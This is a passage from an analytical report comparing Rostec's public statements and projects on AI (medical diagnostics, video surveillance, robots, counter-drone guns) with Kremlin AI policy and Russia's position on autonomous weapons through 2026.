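OneCell's founder, Alexander Ninburg, said its algorithms had outperformed those of three foreign competitors, Paige AI, Owkin and Proscia. He didn't say which cancers or images the test covered, or who ran it. The million diagnoses measure use, not accuracy, and it isn't clear how much the software contributed to each one.

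Chemezov called OneCell's work a revolution in cancer diagnosis. He took the waiting list for its analyses, which stretched to the end of 2025, as proof of demand, but the list could equally mean that OneCell had too little capacity. According to the government's transcript, he told Mishustin in July 2026 that an "onco-scanner" was now registered and installed at three leading cancer centres, and that a diagnosis took two or three minutes. It is unclear whether this is OneCell's product.

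### NtechLab's cameras

NtechLab, which Rostec calls a partner, sells software that interprets video. Its NtechCity system monitors rubbish-collection points for overflowing bins, fires and cars that block the lorries. In a May 2024 press release, Rostec said that the system had passed trials in five cities, from Nizhny Novgorod to Khabarovsk, and that talks about commercial use were under way. Rostec also suggested that fines for illegal dumping and bad parking could help pay for the system, but the release included no error rate. This is a serious omission because a city that relies on fines to recover its costs has less reason to look for mistakes.

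NtechLab is better known for face recognition. Press reports name it as a supplier to Moscow's camera network, which police have used to find and detain protesters. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a protester's rights to privacy and free expression, in part by using face recognition to identify and arrest him. The European Union reportedly sanctioned NtechLab in July 2023 over the use of its technology against protesters. Rostec's announcement about cleaner courtyards did not mention the company's face recognition work, the court ruling or the sanctions.

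Rostec has since brought NtechLab's software into one of its own factories. At Yakovlev's plant in Komsomolsk-on-Amur, cameras will check whether workers are wearing helmets and other protective gear and alert a control room if they aren't, according to Lenta.ru's *При строительстве самолетов SJ-100 начнут использовать нейросети* (2026). The headline means that neural networks will be used in building SJ-100 aircraft, but the AI only monitors workers' safety, which is a reasonable use.

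### Robots and falling profits

In the July 2026 meeting with Mishustin, Chemezov said Rostec was making up to 550 robots a year and planned to reach 6,000 a year by 2030, which would require output to grow by about 80% annually. The robots lift between 3 and 30 kilograms and do jobs such as welding, gluing and assembly, while people supervise, adjust and repair them, Lenta.ru reported. Chemezov put the Russian share of production at about 75%.

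These are industrial robot arms, which car factories have used since the 1960s, and the reported remarks don't mention AI. Russia may well need them, but the plan is to make at home what other countries already make in large numbers, a strategy Chemezov's column advised against. The truck maker KAMAZ has promised robots closer to what the column called for, with human-like hands and the ability to learn new skills, but it hasn't yet put them on the market.

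Money is the other difficulty. Rostec's profit fell to 76.4 billion roubles in 2025, less than two kopecks for each rouble of revenue, compared with nearly four the year before. The fall supports Chemezov's claim that Rostec can't finance new industries by itself. It doesn't show that interest rates caused the fall, since rising wages or the prices the state pays for weapons could also have reduced profits.

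Chemezov said that output per worker rose 20% in 2025 and that he expected it to rise another 11% in 2026, to 6.9 million roubles. This measure seems to be revenue divided by the number of employees, because that calculation gives about 6.2 million roubles for 2025, and adding 11% gives 6.9 million. It would rise with inflation or a large arms contract even if no factory had installed any AI.

Mishustin's response was much like the column. He said that making products Russia used to import was no longer enough, and that the country had to create advanced ones with fundamentally new characteristics. But when Chemezov raised the shortage of money, the prime minister moved on to medicines and medical equipment. Without state funding, Rostec can still afford cameras, coding agents and software for paperwork. The new industries Chemezov wrote about would cost far more, and he has not said publicly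 which AI project he would fund first or how much it would need.

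## Do Rostec's statements follow the Kremlin's line on AI?

Rostec's statements only partly follow the Kremlin's line. Rostec and the government describe similar plans for using AI against drones, and both talk about technological independence. But Rostec's companies were announcing AI projects before Russia had a national AI strategy, and Chemezov has asked for money that Putin hasn't publicly promised. Published summaries of Chemezov's 2026 reports to Putin and Mishustin don't mention AI. The overlap probably comes from the war and Rostec's dependence on Defence Ministry orders more than from Kremlin instructions on what to say.

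### From "ruler of the world" to sovereign AI

On 1 September 2017 Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly on it and that Russia would share its know-how. Analysts often quote the first remark to explain Russia's interest in military AI. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, argues that this is too simple because Russian leaders also wanted to guard a very long border with fewer soldiers, make up for a smaller defence budget than America's or China's, and win recognition as a great power.

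Official interest in AI predated the remark, as a presidential decree of December 2016 had already listed AI and machine learning among Russia's scientific priorities. Putin approved the first national AI strategy in October 2019, with goals for 2030, and said the next month that Russia "must, and can" become one of the global leaders. His February 2024 revision added numerical targets, such as increasing sales of AI development services from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion in 2030. According to the Moscow university HSE, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko has described the aim as leading in the use of AI as well as in its creation.

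Technological sovereignty, the goal of making critical technology without depending on foreign suppliers, predates the sanctions that followed the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nadibaidze, writing the month before the invasion, quoted Putin's call for it in AI. The sanctions made the goal more urgent. Putin now also speaks of sovereign AI, meaning models that Russians build and control inside Russia. At Sber's yearly AI Journey conference in November 2025, he stressed the need to protect sovereign research, according to TASS. He also presented nuclear power as a way to expand computing, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*.

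Defence became more prominent in December 2025. Putin and his Security Council of top security officials discussed further measures to develop AI for defence, according to the OECD's *Russia Discusses AI Development for National Defense* (2025). That entry is an AI-generated summary of news reports, several of which cover a 26 December meeting on the state armaments programme, where Putin spoke of using AI to strengthen Russia's advantage in weapons. It is unclear whether this was the same meeting as the Security Council discussion. The armaments programme probably matters more to Rostec, because it guides what the state will buy over the next decade.

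On 10 April 2026 Putin held a Kremlin meeting on AI with officials and IT company representatives. He wanted Russia to develop and train its own models without relying on foreign software libraries, and he linked AI to defence, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). He also announced a new body to develop and coordinate AI strategy, according to GMT8 Press' *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026).

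### Putin's speech of 26 November 2026

Putin's latest AI Journey speech was mostly about AI agents, Russian models and the infrastructure to run them. According to RIA Novosti, he said AI had reached a "qualitatively different level of autonomy". Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Putin said they had only answered questions a couple of years earlier, but now controlled agents that plan work, use other devices and correct their own mistakes.

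He proposed updating the national strategy and extending it to 2036. Russia would keep developing its own foundation models and set its own requirements for their safety, quality and behaviour. His first reason, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), was that Russia must not end up in a situation where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. His second was that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of people.

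Most of Putin's practical proposals were about infrastructure. He called for data centres, better power grids and cooling systems, and large and small nuclear plants. Reports published alongside Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) said he had also proposed public-private partnerships to build data centres faster and had said that AI could help Russia cope with its limited population. The point about population is close to one of the motives Nadibaidze identified in 2022.

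He was more cautious about cost. He said that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, that their long-term commercial success is probably "not guaranteed", and that banks that lend to such projects are taking a risk.

His main reported remark on military AI was a warning that, with more autonomous systems and AI agents, AI could become "an even more powerful tool" for creation or for harm, including in the military sphere. RIA Novosti used "weapon" in its headline, but its quotation has *orudie* (a tool or instrument), not *oruzhie* (a weapon). Sputnik's English account also uses "weapon", which makes the remark sound more like a plan to build arms. Putin wanted to protect the state and critical infrastructure without excessive bans. Sputnik's account doesn't mention Rostec.

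### Did Putin take back the 2017 remark?

News outlets disagreed within hours about whether Putin had changed his claim that the leader in AI will rule the world. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that he had revised it, because he now said that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority and that people and autonomous systems have to work together. Infox's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026) reported that he had repeated it, but the only words it quotes directly on the point are "I said this 10 years ago". The part about ruling the world is a paraphrase.

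Both outlets could be right about what Putin said. He may still believe that the leader in AI will dominate the world, but now thinks that having the newest model isn't enough to become the leader. Sputnik's account supports the remark about superiority but doesn't mention ruling the world. Only the Kremlin's transcript can settle whether he repeated the old phrase, so "revised" is best treated as RBC's interpretation.

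### How strong is Russia in AI?

The official line assumes that Russia can build competitive AI by itself. On 19 November 2026, after meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Putin said that Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Five days later, according to RIA Novosti, Mishustin said that Russia had the full technological chain for creating large generative models, even without borrowing open components, and everything it needed to produce world-class AI.

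Kiselev's July 2026 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment takes the opposite view, calling Russia "not even a contender" in its title, but the two sides are partly talking about different things. Mishustin's narrower claim is plausible, since Sber and Yandex develop large models, and it answers a real criticism. T-Bank, for example, built its T-Pro model on Qwen, an open Chinese model. But being able to train a model doesn't make it as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

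The chain is also incomplete if it includes chips. Russia has no factory that makes advanced AI processors, and the United States, the European Union and Taiwan restricted chip exports to it in 2022. Companies can get around export controls, as the Nvidia computers in Russian drones suggest, but a country that depends on smuggled or resold chips isn't sovereign in the sense Putin means. His worry about the "button" is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chain is already complete.

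Russia's AI industry looks small by Mishustin's own sales figure. He put the market for AI development services at almost 37 billion roubles in 2025, three times the 2022 level. That is about $450 million at November's exchange rate, or less than 1% of Rostec's revenue. The figure probably leaves out much of what banks and technology companies spend on their own AI. The 2030 target is achievable because it requires growth of only about 10% a year, but meeting it wouldn't put Russia among the leaders.

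Putin's claim of a global advantage is therefore not credible for AI as a whole, though he may have meant something narrower, such as energy for data centres. Nadibaidze judged in 2022 that Russia was better at automated and remotely controlled weapons than at integrating machine learning into them. Much of what Rostec has announced since fits that assessment.

### The two records side by side

| Date | Government | Rostec and linked companies | Comparison |
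| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | September: Putin says the leader in AI will rule the world | July: Kalashnikov announces a gun module with neural networks | The company spoke first |
| 2018–2019 | October 2019: national AI strategy | October 2018: Rostec opens an AI centre in Voronezh | Rostec was a year earlier; both wanted more specialists |
| 2025 | November: Putin stresses sovereign research and computing power | June: Chemezov asks for cheap money for new industries | Both want independence, but their priorities differ |
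| April–May 2026 | 10 April: Putin calls for sovereign models and links AI to defence | 7 May: Chemezov reports to Putin; TASS's summary has no AI | Little overlap |
| June 2026 | 29 June: Belousov says AI is entering air defence | Mid-June: Rostec plans neural-network counter-drone systems | Same priority, 12 days apart |
| November 2026 | 26 November: Putin discusses agents, models and data centres | 24 November: Chemezov praises a gun that aims itself | Two days apart, but different subjects |

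The early dates show that Rostec's companies took up AI before Putin drew public attention to it. They don't show that the companies led, because the government had been encouraging work on AI and military robots before 2017.

### A test case: air defence

On 29 June 2026 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that AI was being actively introduced into air defence and that the result was due by November, according to Business FM's *Белоусов: ИИ активно внедряется в ПВО, результат должен быть реализован к ноябрю* (2026). Twelve days earlier, a Rostec expert had described a plan for neural-network systems against drones.

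Rostec's statement came 12 days before the ministry's, far too short a time for either to have started a weapons programme in response to the other. Rostec had already launched its Citadel gun in May, which must have taken a long time to develop. The ministry and Rostec, its main supplier, were presumably discussing the same work in private, and either could have mentioned it first in public.

Belousov also said that the situation in drone defence changed every two or three months. At that pace, the threat could change about twice between his statement and the November deadline. In October both the Defence Ministry and Rostec credited AI for Citadel's performance. That would fit a programme nearing its deadline, but Belousov didn't link the target to Citadel in his reported remarks, and the ministry doesn't appear to have announced that it met the target.

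Defence Minister Andrei Belousov gave war correspondents a fairly modest description of AI in drones, saying they use it to lock onto targets and to navigate, according to Vedomosti's *Белоусов: ИИ в российских дронах применяется для распознавания целей и навигации* (2026). Rostec's weapons director, by contrast, has called its anti-aircraft guns "robots". Belousov's account is more believable here, since he is the customer and has less reason than the seller to exaggerate what one product can do.

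### Where they part

Rostec and the Kremlin differ most clearly on money. In his 2025 column, Chemezov asked the state for cheap loans, while Putin warned lenders in his November speech. Putin's warning was about the most expensive models, not factory inspection cameras, so the two positions don't strictly conflict. But he proposed support for data centres and nuclear plants, which would help Sber and the nuclear corporation Rosatom more directly than Rostec.

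Chemezov's and Putin's views on catching up in AI partly overlap. Chemezov argued against copying Western technologies, and Putin now doubts that the newest models guarantee superiority. Yet Putin still wants Russia to develop its own foundation models, which means competing where American and Chinese companies are strongest. Rostec has left that work to others, and its aircraft designers, for instance, are testing Sber's GigaChat.

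Rostec and Putin also describe the role of people differently. Putin spoke in November of people and AI working together, while Rostec's managers tend to play down the operator's role. Rostec also doesn't seem to have said anything about the values of AI models, although this was one of Putin's main arguments for sovereign AI. Its silence is unsurprising because it makes guns and engines, but an organisation told to repeat the official line would probably have mentioned the subject.

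The meeting of 7 May is the most telling case. Less than four weeks after Putin had linked AI to defence, Chemezov reported to him in person and said, "We are, after all, a defense company." According to TASS's summary of the main points, Rostec had fulfilled 99.5% of the state defence order, begun supplying the Sarma rocket launcher and developed Scalpel, a new loitering munition. Chemezov praised Scalpel's manoeuvrability, and the rest of the summary is about aircraft, buses and cars.

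TASS's summary is selective, so he may have mentioned AI in passing, and the Kremlin's transcript is the better record. But the summary includes a detail as small as the range of an electric bus and leaves out AI, so TASS's editors clearly didn't consider AI one of his main points.

### Russia's position on autonomous weapons

Russia opposes new international limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, it was one of three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on them, while 166 voted in favor. Iulia Zhdanova, a Russian diplomat, explained Russia's reasoning at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) on 26 February 2025. In *Responsible military use of new and emerging technologies*, Zhdanova (2025) argued that existing law fully covers these weapons and doesn't need adapting. She saw "no compelling reasons" for new bans or restrictions.

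Zhdanova said that people must keep control of AI weapons so that armies obey international law, but she wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods of control". She rejected a declaration on human control that a group of countries had announced in Paris that month. She also argued that suitable weapons could be far more efficient than human operators and make fewer mistakes.

Some of this caution is reasonable, because states don't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and a ban on something undefined would be hard to enforce. But if each state decides for itself what control means, the promise to keep it rules out very little. A government could meet that promise by requiring a person to approve every shot, or by requiring a person only to switch the weapon on and choose the area it guards.

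Rostec's statements easily fit this position. In Chemezov's account of Citadel, a person presses the button, which is more control than Zhdanova's statement requires. Even a gun that fired by itself might comply if an officer had turned it on. Zhdanova's argument about efficiency is also close to Rostec's sales pitch. However, almost anything an arms maker said would fit such a loose position, so the match is poor evidence that Rostec follows the diplomats.

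Zhdanova's claim that no working models of lethal autonomous weapons existed fits Rostec's advertising less well. If Rostec's guns really were automated at every stage, as its weapons director said, Russia would have had something very close to such a weapon by 2026.

### Why do the statements overlap?

Putin's AI Journey speeches lead to formal orders, such as the list he issued on 3 January 2026 after the previous conference, which a presentation on ib-bank.ru cites. At least some of the government's orders on AI probably reach Rostec, but being told to develop AI doesn't oblige the company to talk about it. If Rostec were under orders to do so, Chemezov would presumably use Putin's phrases in Putin's presence, and he would have mentioned AI when he praised Citadel in November. He does neither in the published accounts.

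Rostec's interest in courting the state as a customer better explains its statements on AI. Nadibaidze describes Russia's arms industry as responding to needs set by the top leadership, and Rostec depends on the state for most of its revenue. This would also explain why Rostec mentions AI in press releases and at exhibitions, where buyers want to know what a weapon can do, but not in reports to Putin, who wants to know whether it has delivered what the state ordered.

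The war is enough to explain why Rostec and Belousov both favour AI in air defence. On the day of Belousov's remarks, Vedomosti carried a report that Russian forces had shot down 415 Ukrainian drones in 24 hours. With attacks on that scale, a defence minister and an arms maker would both turn to automatic detection and aiming without coordinating. Military need is hard to separate from the commercial motive, because the war creates both the need and the orders.

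Chemezov is close to Putin, so he could have influenced the Kremlin's line. Putin also expressed his doubts about the newest models 17 months after Chemezov advised against trying to catch up. But Putin could have found the idea elsewhere, since Nadibaidze cites a Russian military newspaper that argued in 2019 for focusing on key trends instead of catching up in everything.

Sber is more likely than Rostec to influence what Putin says about AI. It hosts his main AI speeches and sells one of the country's leading models. Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world* (2025) reports that he also received a 90-minute briefing at Sber's headquarters in November 2025, which compared AI development around the world. If Rostec shapes AI policy, it probably does so less visibly, in decisions about which weapons the armaments programme will fund.
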